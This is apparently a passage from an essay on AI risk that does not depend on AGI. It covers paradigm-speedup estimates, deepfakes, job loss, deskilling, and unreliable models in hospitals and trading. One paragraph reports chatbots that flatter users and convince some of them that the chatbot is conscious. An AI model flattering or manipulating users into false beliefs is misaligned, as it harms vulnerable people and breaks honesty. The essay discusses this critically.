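If half the work went ten times faster, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster. Ten years would then contain about 18 years of progress at the old pace. Under Alexander's rule, that would raise the chance of a successor to the transformer from 53% to 67%, and the chance of a successor to deep learning from 38% to 53%. These figures have all the rule's weaknesses, and nobody has measured *f* or *k* for the invention of new paradigms.

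### Harm that doesn't wait for AGI

The argument that the paradigm's limits make the risk low also assumes that only general, human-level agents can do serious harm. Sublime rejects this assumption as firmly as he rejects fears of AGI. He warns of deepfake disinformation, lost jobs, unclear legal responsibility when a system fails, and the use of game-playing methods in war. He also worries that people will stop practising basic skills such as writing and programming, and that too few will have the expertise to go beyond what AI can do.

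Some of these harms get worse if the critics are right. In a hospital, a model that loses track of long procedures or states falsehoods fluently is more dangerous than a reliable one. Sublime asks what will happen when such systems face situations their designers didn't foresee, in health care or in financial markets where they trade against each other.

Russell also describes what he calls AI-induced psychosis. He receives messages from people who have become convinced that their chatbot is conscious, some of whom write because the chatbot told them to. He partly blames chatbots' habit of flattering their users (Stellar Moments), which they can do without a plan or a world model.

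Harm on a much larger scale might not require AGI either. Shapira suggested to Byrnes that a system limited to what people already know could still do enormous damage, because people have already written down how to do many destructive things. Byrnes doubts that language models could wipe out humanity and then run the world by themselves, but he finds this only "reassuring a little bit". He didn't rule out other catastrophes from them, and he encourages other researchers to work on the safety of today's models while he works on their successor.
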